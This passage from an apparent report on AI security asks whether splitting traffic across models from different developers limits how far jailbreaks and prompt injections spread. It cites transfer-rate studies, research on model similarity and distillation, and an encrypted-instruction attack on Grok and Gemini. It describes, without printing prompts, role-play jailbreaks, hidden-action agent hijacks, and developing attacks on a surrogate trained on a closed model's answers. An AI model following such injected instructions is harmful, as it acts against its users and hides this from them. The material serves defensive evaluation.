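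Models from the same developer can still differ a lot in their vulnerability to the same attacks when their versions are further apart. In its September 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes a test of web-browsing agents using attacks developed on Claude Opus 4.7. In some sessions, a filter switched the work from Fable 5.1 to an older model, usually Opus 4.8. Judging from the published figures, the attacks succeeded in about 17% of the sessions that Opus 4.8 took over and about 1% of those that stayed with Fable 5.1. The filter chose which sessions to switch, so they were not a random sample, but the large gap fits the idea that an attack transfers best to a close successor of the model it was written for.

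### What these rates mean for a mix

These rates can go straight into the reach formula. Take an operator who splits traffic evenly between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 VL, and assume for now that an attack always works on its source. An attack found on Opus reaches

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × (44% to 81%) = 72% to about 90%

and an attack found on Qwen3 VL reaches

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 0% = 50%

The operator's alternatives are to run everything on one model or the other:

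| Reach of an attack found on | Everything on Opus 4.5 | Even split | Everything on Qwen3 VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 72–90% | 44–81% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 50% | 100% |

If an operator uses only Opus, switching half the traffic to Qwen3 VL slightly limits the rare attacks that beat Opus but exposes that half to many attacks that fail against Opus. The split looks better for an operator who uses only Qwen3 VL, but moving all traffic to Opus would reduce exposure more.

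Adding more developers makes little difference. Suppose the operator splits traffic equally among Opus, Qwen3 VL and two models from the weaker end of the Arena. An attack found on Opus then reaches 58% to 86% of traffic, and one found on Qwen3 VL reaches 38% to 57%.

Assuming that attacks always work on the model they were found on makes mixing models look more protective than it is. Dziemian and colleagues report only that at least half of the attacks found on Claude models worked on their source again. If exactly half did, an attack found on Opus would reach, on average, 50% of an operator's traffic if the operator used Opus alone, and 47% to 66% if it split traffic evenly between Opus and Qwen3 VL. Splitting traffic could therefore increase the reach of these attacks, because some might work better on Qwen3 VL than on Opus.

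The average success rate is simpler. An even split between the best and worst models in the Arena, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, has an expected rate of

(0.5% + 8.5%) ÷ 2 = 4.5%

This is nine times the rate for Opus alone and roughly half the rate for Gemini alone. These figures count only attacks that met all of a scenario's conditions, which usually included concealment from the user. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and robust models such as Opus did so in 1% to 3%. If harmful actions count whether or not the user notices them, the average for the split is around 9%.

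### How much effort an attack takes

A transfer matrix gives every attack the same weight, although some take far longer to find than others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) times how long its own expert attackers take to find one. They eventually broke every system, but the time they needed rose sharply within six months. AISI puts the increase at 40-fold for requests about biological misuse.

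The differences between developers at any one time are smaller but still large. Davies said in December 2025 that the latest models from some providers took around 30 minutes to break, while those from others took around five hours. Within a single model, it took about five hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes to break those against other harmful requests, because companies had built dedicated protection for a narrow set of topics. Davies calls the time needed to break a model a fairly rough measure, and it also depends on the attackers, who keep improving.

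An operator can consider how long a jailbreak takes to find together with how much traffic it reaches. Suppose traffic is split evenly between a model that takes 30 minutes to break and one that takes five hours, and that jailbreaks transfer between them as unevenly as in the Arena. A jailbreak found on the weaker model would reach 50% of the traffic, while one found on the stronger model would reach 72% to 90% but take ten times as long to find. Most attackers would probably stop after breaking the weaker model, unless the valuable targets were all on the stronger one.

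Transfer rates can also vary by topic. Jailbreaks might transfer often between two models on requests for phishing emails but very rarely on requests about pathogens if only one developer runs a strong biology filter. An operator concerned about a specific harm needs a separate matrix of transfer rates for it.

### Chat jailbreaks found on weak models

The Arena's most reassuring result is that attacks on Qwen3 VL almost never worked on Claude models. Tests of chat jailbreaks are less reassuring. *JailBound* (2026), from November 2026, used an automated method to build attacks on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and then sent them to other developers' models without further adjustment:

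| Target model | Transfer success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.2% |
| Gemma-3-9B-IT | 43.9% |

The targets rank in a similar order to the Arena, with Claude the most resistant and small open models the least, but the attack success rates are very different. Attacks from a Qwen model succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 in about 21% of cases here, compared with 1% in the Arena.

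Several things could explain the gap. An Arena attacker had to control an agent's actions, usually without the user noticing, while a chat attacker only needs a harmful answer. An automated search can also keep refining an attack after its first success, whereas a contestant looking for prizes has a reason to move on to the next target. Part of the 21% could also be requests that Sonnet 4.5 would have answered without any attack, so a fair comparison must also include how often it answers the plain requests.

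*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tested attacks that use invented earlier conversation to prepare a model for a harmful request. Among open-weight models, transfer depended strongly on direction, and the largest model resisted most of the attacks found on the others. But attacks developed on a single open-weight model also worked at high rates, without adaptation, on closed frontier models from other developers.

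The Arena results are somewhat reassuring for operators mainly worried about instructions hidden in email, but operators of public chatbots shouldn't assume that a jailbreak developed on a free model won't work on other models.

### Later results on 2026 models

The models in both competitions date from 2025 or earlier. Gray Swan has since run new rounds of the Arena and turned the best attacks into a benchmark, which it uses to compare newer models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the July results, as the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

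| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The gaps between developers remain wide. If an operator gave half its users an assistant built on Opus 5 and the other half one built on GPT-5.6 Sol, and each attacker could reach only one of them, the average would be 11%, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5 alone. Models from the same developer can also differ. In the table, Luna was more than twice as easy to break as Sol.

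Anthropic's September report gives results from an enlarged version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Attacks on Fable 5.1 had a success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer. For most of the other developers' models, the rate was between 24% and 53%.

These results are the column totals of a transfer matrix. They show how well each model resists attacks that have worked elsewhere, but not whether a given attack on GPT-5.6 Sol also works on Gemini 3.7 Flash, which an operator choosing a pair from the middle of the ranking would need to know. Gray Swan also picked the 1,804 attacks because they transferred well, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary attack transfers.

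The September report leaves out models that were targets in the recent competitions. Anthropic explains that contestants tailor attacks to the models they are given, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than models the contestants never saw. Excluding the targeted models is sensible when comparing targets, but it also means that a newly released model can look robust partly because nobody has attacked it yet.

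Tests with attackers that adapt rank the models differently. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns from its attempts and gets 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. The newest version, which Gray Swan trained on those same scenarios, succeeded in 91% of attempts on Claude Opus 5 and 19% on Claude Sonnet 5, with thinking on and the extra prompt injection filters off. On the July benchmark, Opus 5 had looked about three times safer than Sonnet 5. Filters had passed some of Opus 5's requests to an older model, which makes the comparison less clear, but Anthropic reports that attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Anthropic considers this test much more favorable to the attacker than real conditions. Still, an operator who chose Opus 5 for a coding agent because of its score on known attacks might have chosen the more vulnerable model.

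### Where a transfer matrix can mislead

The most striking row of the Arena's matrix is based on 44 attacks, so its rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 30% to 59% for the measured rate of 44%, and about 67% to 90% for the measured rate of 81%. The measured rate of zero from Qwen3 VL to Opus is more precise because it comes from 276 attacks, which suggests that the true rate is below about 1%.

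Those intervals assume the attacks were independent, which they weren't. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and one person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-copies. Forty-four attacks may therefore represent far fewer distinct ideas.

Participants also carried ideas from model to model. Someone who broke Gemini could rework the attack until it broke Grok, and the organisers would count the new version among the attacks found on Grok. If that version also worked when tested on Gemini, the result would partly reflect how the person had developed it, as well as what the two models share. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate their transfer rates. They gave the models random names for each participant, which stopped people from favouring a brand but not from reusing what had worked.

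The settings matter too. For most models, the organisers switched off thinking, the reasoning a model writes before it replies, to be fair to models that can't do it. Kimi K2 was the only model they tested both ways, and the transferred attacks succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without. Gray Swan later found that some runs labelled "without thinking" for newer Claude models had used thinking, because a default in Anthropic's software had changed.

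The Arena's organisers also asked developers to turn off any filters that normally run around their models. This is reasonable for comparing the models themselves, but the results probably overstate transfer for an operator whose supplier runs those filters in production. The attackers had other advantages that real attackers often lack, such as seeing the whole conversation before writing the injection.

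The choice of attacks can change a success rate more than the choice of model. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of all attempts in the Arena and 2.5% on the rerun set. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan benchmark, on which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time and ten attempts raised the rate to 33.6%. For Opus 5, the rate rose from 2.0% within 15 attempts in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan's results grew by nine scenarios and 670 attacks and the test setup changed.

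### Measuring transfer for a particular deployment

Published transfer matrices cover other people's agents and mostly models that have since been replaced, so an operator choosing between systems should build a small matrix of its own.

1. **Test the systems as deployed.** Use the real system prompts, tools, filters and thinking settings, and log which model produced each answer. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1, and all the successful attacks came from those. A tester who recorded only the name on the request would have blamed the wrong model.

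2. **Choose the harms that matter and write down what counts as success.** For an agent, record separately whether it took the harmful action and whether it hid this from the user. Keep a separate matrix for any topic with its own filter.

3. **Collect a similar number of attacks on every model.** Around 100 per model gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way for a rate near 50%. Different people should attack different models, at least at first, so that they don't carry ideas across. Robust models will need more working hours to yield the same number, and those hours are worth recording as a measure of effort. Gray Swan's public testing software can help, but the 95 attacks it released with the Arena are no use for testing closed models, since they are the ones that failed there.

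4. **Rerun every attack on every model, including its source.** Five runs per pairing show which attacks work reliably. With four models and 100 attacks from each, this comes to 8,000 runs. Send the plain harmful requests as well, with no attack attached, to see which ones the models would answer anyway.

5. **Judge all the results in the same way.** The judge should not know which model produced a reply. If the judge is itself a language model, have people check a sample from each target, because a judge that is too lenient with one model's style would distort a whole column.

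6. **Group near-copies before calculating the rates.** Thirty versions of one template are closer to one attack than to thirty. Report the number of distinct attacks beside each rate, with a margin of error.

7. **Put the rates into the reach formula, using the measured rerun rate for each source.** Then list the individual attacks that reached the most traffic, and plan for those.

8. **Let skilled testers rework the attacks that failed to transfer.** Give them a fixed time, such as a day for each pair of models. If a few small edits get most of the attacks through, the low rates in the matrix describe only attackers who don't bother to edit.

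9. **Repeat the test when a supplier changes its model or filters.** Old attacks are a quick check for this, but each round also needs new ones found on the new version. Otherwise a supplier that has merely patched last year's attacks will look like a supplier that has fixed the weakness.

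## Choosing models whose weaknesses differ

A transfer matrix takes thousands of runs for even four models, so an operator has to narrow the field before testing. Picking models from different companies would work if each jailbreak exploited an accident of one company's refusal training, since another company's model would usually resist it. But if jailbreaks exploit something that many language models learn in common, transfer depends on how similar two models are, regardless of who sells them.

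Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the second explanation in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open-weight models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They rewrote 313 harmful requests with 33 jailbreak methods, which gave 10,329 prompts. They then collected ten answers to each prompt from each model, about two million in total, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). A prompt's strength against a model is the average score of that model's ten answers, and the prompt counts as a success if at least one of them scores 0.5 or higher.

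For nearly one prompt in five, the scores for the ten answers covered the full range from 0 to 1, so a tester who took only one answer could easily record a failure to transfer where a second try would have worked. In a later talk on the research, Angell (2026) said that even ten answers are far too few to catch rare failures.

### Measuring how alike two models are

As a language model processes a prompt, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called representations. Prompts that the model treats as similar get similar numbers. Two models' lists can differ in length, and the same position can mean different things in each, so comparing the numbers directly is no use. But it is possible to compare which prompts each model puts close together. Angell and colleagues did this in four steps:

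1. Send both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts.
2. For each prompt, record the representation of its last token (a word or piece of a word), four fifths of the way through the model's layers.
3. For each prompt, find the 100 other prompts whose representations in that model are closest. Each of these is a link from the prompt to a neighbour.
4. Divide the number of links that both models have by the number that at least one has.

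In a toy version with four prompts, each prompt has one neighbour. Model A groups the prompts by task type, while model B gives more weight to their subject.

| Prompt | Nearest in A | Nearest in B | Shared link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta recipe | Dinner plan | Poem about soup | No |
| Dinner plan | Pasta recipe | Pasta recipe | Yes |
| Poem about soup | Poem about the sea | Pasta recipe | No |
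| Poem about the sea | Poem about soup | Poem about soup | Yes |

Each model has four links, two of which they share. Together they have six distinct links, so their similarity is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33.

Even scores that look low can reflect substantial overlap. Gemma-2 27B and Qwen-2.5 14B, which come from different companies, scored 0.28, meaning that they shared about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, compared with about one expected by chance. Scores above 0.5, which correspond to about 67 shared neighbours, were rare. Models from different companies can therefore have a lot in common, even apart from how they refuse.

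The prompts are deliberately harmless, so that a high score doesn't simply reflect two models refusing the same things. As a result, the score can miss differences in refusal training. A listener at Angell's talk pointed out that a Llama model before refusal training and the same model afterwards would represent harmless prompts almost identically but behave very differently when attacked. Angell accepted that someone could construct such a case.

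### Very similar models share jailbreaks

Angell and colleagues measured transfer by how well a prompt's strength against one model (the source) predicts its success against another (the target). They used a standard statistic called AUROC, which here is the chance that a prompt that worked on the target was stronger against the source than a prompt that failed on the target. An AUROC of 50% means that strength against the source doesn't help predict success on the target, and 100% means that it predicts success perfectly. For each pair of models, they averaged the AUROCs for the two directions.

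No pair of very similar models had a low score, while scores for dissimilar pairs varied and some were high. High similarity is therefore a good reason to be wary of a pair, but a pair shouldn't be accepted just because its models are dissimilar. Some dissimilar pairs probably scored high because certain jailbreak methods work better than others on nearly every model, which would make a method's strength on one model a fair guide to its strength on the rest.

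These scores are not transfer rates, so they can't be used in the reach formula. Suppose 200 attacks beat the source and ten of them also beat the target. If those ten were the strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 100%, but the transfer rate would be 5%.

The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence that buyers of much larger models should worry. Only six of the 20 models have 14 billion parameters or more, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, so the trend is based on just 15 pairs. The representations also came from the layer that predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship look slightly stronger than it is.

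Angell reported that pairs of models from different families were less similar than pairs from the same family. We would expect this when a company reuses its training data or trains small models on the answers of larger ones. It also fits the results of Gray Swan's competition, where attacks transferred at high rates between models in the same developer's family.

### Training one model on another's answers

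A correlation between similarity and transfer could have another cause, so Angell and colleagues made models more alike and measured transfer again. They used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the answers of another (the teacher).

In the largest of three experiments, researchers trained Qwen-2.5 14B on Gemma-2 27B's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. They never asked Gemma anything harmful. They added 5,120 of Qwen's own refusals to the training data, because training on harmless answers alone tends to weaken a model's safeguards. One pass through this data raised the pair's similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to 59. The other two pairs, which also combined models from different companies, gained 0.10 to 0.12.

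In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong against the student then worked better on the teacher. This held for the original 10,329 prompts and for new strings the team built on the student with an automated search. Angell described the gain for the new strings as marginal in the smallest pair, but almost 50% and more in the larger ones.

The result for the original prompts can be interpreted in a less worrying way. The teacher never changed, so its weaknesses stayed the same. Suppose a student at first fails on 200 attacks, 40 of which also work on the teacher, and after training fails on only 100, including the same 40. The transfer rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but the number of attacks that work on both models is still 40.

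One well-known role-play jailbreak had an average score of almost 0.9 against Qwen-2.5 7B but did poorly against Llama-3.1 8B. Training Qwen on Llama's harmless answers made it much more resistant to the jailbreak. A model trained on another model's answers can evidently pick up that model's strengths as well as its weaknesses.

The new strings are better evidence of shared weaknesses, because strings built on the trained student jailbroke the unchanged teacher more often than strings built on the original student did. The tests covered only three pairs and one training recipe, but the results support the view that similarity causes jailbreaks to transfer.

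A model trained on a rival's answers may therefore share the rival's weaknesses, even if every answer was harmless. Zou, Wang and colleagues had already suspected that Vicuna shared weaknesses with OpenAI's models for this reason. Attackers can also buy harmless answers from a closed model, train an open one on them and develop their jailbreaks there, without sending the developer requests that might get their account banned.

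### Role-play transfers better than ciphers

The 2026 version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, by Angell and colleagues, adds a comparison of jailbreak types. Persona jailbreaks, which use a character or an invented expert to make a request seem acceptable, transferred far more often than ciphers, which scramble or encode the request. The researchers argue that attacks in ordinary language exploit what models have in common, while ciphers rely on the quirks of one model.

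A simpler reason is that a cipher works only if the model can decode it. In Angell's example, a model given a request for malware with all the vowels removed replied with ordinary advice about logging in to a remote computer, which is no use to the attacker. Models differ in how well they read scrambled text, so such an attack can fail on the next model for reasons unrelated to its safeguards. This obstacle should shrink as models get better at decoding.

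Role-play attacks don't face that obstacle. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) describes persona prompts that were evolved by automated search on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and then applied directly to models from Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek. On one benchmark, a persona evolved on GPT-4o-mini cut refusals by 70% on GPT-4o and by 50% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, so the attack was weaker on another company's model but kept much of its effect. Policy Puppetry, the 2025 attack that worked on all 21 models tested, also relied on role-play.

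*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) presents evidence that different kinds of jailbreak may exploit a common mechanism inside a model. Angell, by contrast, suggested that some attacks work through different mechanisms. Either way, two models that differ only in their response to ciphers make a poor pair, because an attacker can use role-play instead.

### An encrypted attack on Grok and Gemini

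A case from August 2026 suggests that coded attacks don't have to depend on one model's quirks, and so may work on more than one vendor's products. In *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), Adversa AI, which sells security software for AI agents, describes an attack that hides instructions in strongly encrypted text and supplies the key alongside. Safety filters classify text without running any code, so they can't read the hidden instructions. The chatbot can decrypt them with its code tool, and it tends to trust the result because it came from its own tool.

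Adversa AI published results for two products, and neither resisted the technique altogether:

| Product | Stealing a user's data through a web page | Getting a forbidden answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Worked, and still did on 19 August | No result published |
| Gemini | Did not work | Worked, but much less often by August than in June |

According to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*, Gemini resisted the data theft because its code tool had no access to outside websites, which left the attacker no way to get the data out.

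This limits the finding about ciphers but doesn't contradict it. A model has to decode an older cipher by itself, and models vary in that ability. No model can undo strong encryption that way. It has to run the decryption as code, and any product with a suitable tool will recover the same plain text. The differences in decoding ability that kept ciphers from transferring are therefore gone, and the remaining differences are whether the model will run the code and what its tools can do afterwards. An operator comparing two assistants should therefore compare their tools and permissions as well as the models.

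The case is weaker evidence of a cross-vendor jailbreak than the headlines imply. The two demonstrations had different hidden instructions and different aims, so they show one technique adapted to two products. Adversa AI also gave no success rates, and how ChatGPT or Claude would have fared is unknown.

Grok and Gemini differed more clearly in repair time than in initial weakness. Adversa AI reported the attack to xAI on 3 June and was still waiting for a fix 11 weeks later. It did not report the attack to Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks, yet the attack's success rate against Gemini fell anyway. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) reports that Adversa AI couldn't tell whether new filters, new model versions or both were responsible. An operator using both products would have been exposed through both in June and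 mainly through Grok in August.

### Why image jailbreaks mostly stay with one model

Some attacks hardly transfer between models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used an automated search to create jailbreak images and tested them on more than 40 open models that take in both pictures and text. The images worked on the models they were built for and almost never on others, even when the models shared a language model or an image-processing component. The exceptions were models with the same starting point and slightly different training data, and snapshots of one model from different stages of its training.

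Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on a model's input can transfer to other models, while attacks on its internal representations mostly can't, because models may arrange those representations differently. Similarly, if one of two maps of the same city is turned sideways, a street address still leads to the same place on both, but "move three centimetres up" does not.

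The mathematical version starts with a model that turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and then reads off its answer using a set of weights w:

answer = w · φ(x)

A second model gives the same answer to every input, but its internal coordinates are rotated by some amount Q. An attack that changes x has an identical effect on both. An attack that adds a push δ directly to the representation changes the first model's answer by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If the rotation is random and the representation has H numbers, the average size of the effect on the second model, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is about

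√(2 ÷ πH)

For H = 4,096, the size used in Llama-3.1 8B, this is 1.2%, and the push is as likely to help the second model as to harm it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation.

Their experiments support the idea fairly well. They built attacks that skip the text stage and insert numbers directly into a language model. On eight separately developed models, these attacks could break the model they were built for but very rarely affected another. They then made 12 variants of a small Llama model by training it further on three datasets. Many attacks built for one of these related models worked equally well on the others.

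Image attacks resemble the internal attacks because an adapter translates each picture into the language model's representations, and every model's adapter does this differently. Models process text in a more standard way. When Gupta and colleagues attacked the same kind of vision-language models with text strings, success rates on models not used to develop the attack ranged from 0% to 100%. There was some sign that the strings transferred better between models built on the same language model.

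This is compatible with the work on similarity, which attributes the transfer of text jailbreaks to shared representations. The similarity measure compares only which prompts are neighbours in each model, so two models can score as similar while their coordinates differ completely, just as rotating a map moves every street but keeps the same streets next to each other. Text jailbreaks seem to transfer only when models relate prompts to one another in similar ways, while internal attacks need the coordinates themselves to match.

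The image results should reassure operators only slightly, since anyone who can send a chatbot a picture can usually send it text too. The results also come from computer-optimised images and from models that attach an image component to an existing language model. A photograph of written instructions is closer to a text attack, and models built for text and images from the start may behave differently. The more useful finding is that relatives of a single model are so alike internally that even attacks that transfer almost nowhere else transfer among them.

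### What to look for in a pair

A different company name is weak evidence that two models have different weaknesses. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training Meta's Llama on answers from its own model, R1. An operator who paired it with Llama would have models from two developers but built on the same base model. Pairing it with R1 would combine it with the model whose answers it was trained on. Two suppliers that both adapt the same open model should count as one supplier until tests show that their models' weaknesses differ.

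An operator can ask each supplier which base model it started from, whether it trained on another company's outputs, and which filters and tools surround the model. Even an honest supplier's answer about outputs may be incomplete, because so much text on the web now comes from chatbots. If two models share a base, or one was trained on the other's outputs, that is a reason not to pair them. Finding no such link is only weak evidence that their weaknesses differ, because models from separate developers learn from much of the same public text.

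Customers can't compute the similarity measure for closed models because the developers don't let them see the representations. They have to compare the models' behaviour instead, by building a small transfer matrix and breaking it down by type of attack. They should test role-play and other plain-language attacks first because these transfer most readily. How often the models make the same ordinary errors may offer a further clue.

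Behavioural tests matter even more because the relationship Angell and colleagues found may not hold for the much larger systems that most operators buy. They studied open models of up to 70 billion parameters, without the filters that surround commercial products. Filters could make two products less alike, and Angell and colleagues recommend them partly because developers can upgrade them separately from the model. But filters can share weaknesses too. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production* (2025) reports that one encoded attack worked on chat products from Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral. The attack takes advantage of a filter usually having less computing power than the model it protects.

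Difference also has to be weighed against strength. Suppose an operator's main model, A, fails on 10% of attacks, and it is choosing between two partners. B is strong but closely related to A, and C is weaker but unrelated. With invented figures:

| | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's own failure rate | 8% | 20% |
| Share of A's failures that also beat the partner | 60% | 25% |
| Attacks that beat both models | 6% | 2.5% |
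| Average success rate with traffic split evenly | 9% | 15% |
| Average reach of an attack found on A, with traffic split evenly | 80% | 62.5% |

If both models must approve each request, C is the better model to pair with A, even though it is weaker than B. If the operator splits traffic between the models, B lets fewer attacks through, but C does more to limit how far an attack found on A spreads.

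## Testing whether the models fail independently

Whether B or C is the better partner for A depends largely on how many attacks beat both A and its partner. Developers publish failure rates for one model at a time, and multiplying two of these rates shows how often both models fail only if their failures are independent. Researchers have looked for independent failures in programs written by humans, programs written by AI, and jailbreak defenses, and have rarely found them.

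### The formula for joint failure

When two models receive the same input, the rate at which both fail is exactly

joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The share of attacks on which both models fail is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. ρ is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. If each model fails on 10% of attacks, both fail on 1% of attacks when ρ = 0, and on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%, when ρ = 0.5.

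| Failure rate of each model | Both fail, ρ = 0 | Both fail, ρ = 0.1 | Both fail, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.51% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

A small correlation between two models' failures matters more when each model rarely fails. If each fails 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 makes joint failure roughly twice as common as it would be if the failures were independent. At a failure rate of 1%, the same correlation makes it 11 times as common, and at 0.1%, about 100 times. An operator who multiplies the published failure rates of two strong models could therefore underestimate their joint failure rate by a factor of 100.

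A second model can still be worth having. Even with ρ = 0.5, requiring both models to approve each request cuts the failure rate from 10% to 5.5%. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out in their work on layered safeguards that correlation reduces the gain from a second layer but doesn't remove it, provided the second layer stops some of what the first lets through.

The correlation between A and B's failures in the earlier example is only 0.17, but that is enough to double the joint rate from 2% to 4%. The correlation for this pair can't exceed 0.67, because B fails twice as often as A and their failures therefore can't match exactly. This limit makes correlations hard to compare between pairs with different failure rates, so an operator choosing a pair should compare the joint rates directly.

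### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Its advocates assumed that teams who didn't communicate would make unrelated mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out why that assumption tends to fail. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the chance that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on it. The chance that two separately written programs both fail on that input is θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

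joint failure = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second is positive whenever difficulty varies, so two programs then fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers have nothing in common.

The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. Suppose nine attacks in ten are weak and beat 5% of models, while one in ten is strong and beats 55%. The average model then fails on 10% of attacks. But two randomly chosen models both fail on

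0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%

which is more than three times the 1% expected under independence. The models in this example share no data, code or staff. The overlap comes entirely from some attacks being better than others.

The problem gets worse as the spread in difficulty widens. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* adds that the model's quantities are hard to estimate, so the model is more useful for explaining correlated failures than for predicting them in a particular system.

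Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to teams that work by different methods, so that inputs hard for one team may be easy for another. Each method then has its own difficulty, θ₁ or θ₂, for every input:

joint failure = average of θ₁ × average of θ₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance measures whether the two methods find the same inputs hard. If one method does well where the other does badly, it is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than independence predicts. The earlier example with two attack types works this way. A failed on 2% of role-play attacks and 18% of encoded ones, while B failed on 30% and 10%. If the models fail independently within each type, the joint rate is

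½ × (2% × 30%) + ½ × (18% × 10%) = 1.2%

compared with 2% from multiplying the overall rates.

Negative covariance, where two programs fail together less often than independence would predict, occurs but is rare. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compared old human solutions to three programming problems with solutions by 14 language models. On about three quarters of the test inputs for one problem, around 43% of the human programs failed, but only 2.5% of those written by commercial models did. Some pairs of one human and one AI program therefore had negative covariance. Pairs of AI programs from the same pool were more reliable than single programs, but they failed together more often than independence would predict. Mixing two companies' models is probably closer to pairing AI programs from the same pool,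 since the developers use similar methods.

Shared training data is one reason to expect models from different developers to fail on the same attacks. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse a simplified setting in which several models learn from one dataset. If the dataset contains no examples of a rare kind of case, every model can get that case wrong, and retraining on the same data doesn't help. AI companies don't all use one dataset, but a style of attack that hardly appears in public text could be missing from several companies' data.

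### The missile-defense experiment, in 1986 and 2026

Knight and Leveson reported the classic test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, using the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

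Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem they had found hardest, which fits the idea of shared difficulty.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. The researchers gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models from several companies, and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case screening. Across a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. However, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about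 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Programs from different agents often failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in more than half (87 of 158) of the cross-agent pairs in which both programs failed at least once. Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to one geometric calculation. The programs had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many instead computed the circle passing through all three, which can be much larger when the points form a long, thin triangle.

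Majority voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, while a group of three deciding by majority failed on an average of 131. More than half of the individual programs' failures came from one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Two better programs can usually outvote it. Voting helped much less with the mistake that many programs shared. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. The rest failed on about 416 inputs each on average and never on more than 419, so nearly all of the failures that remained after voting probably came from the same few hundred inputs.

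Ron and colleagues tested only one program specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems and found a similar result. Groups of three or five programs written by different models achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, compared with less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%.

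### Why random inputs make a mix look safer than it is

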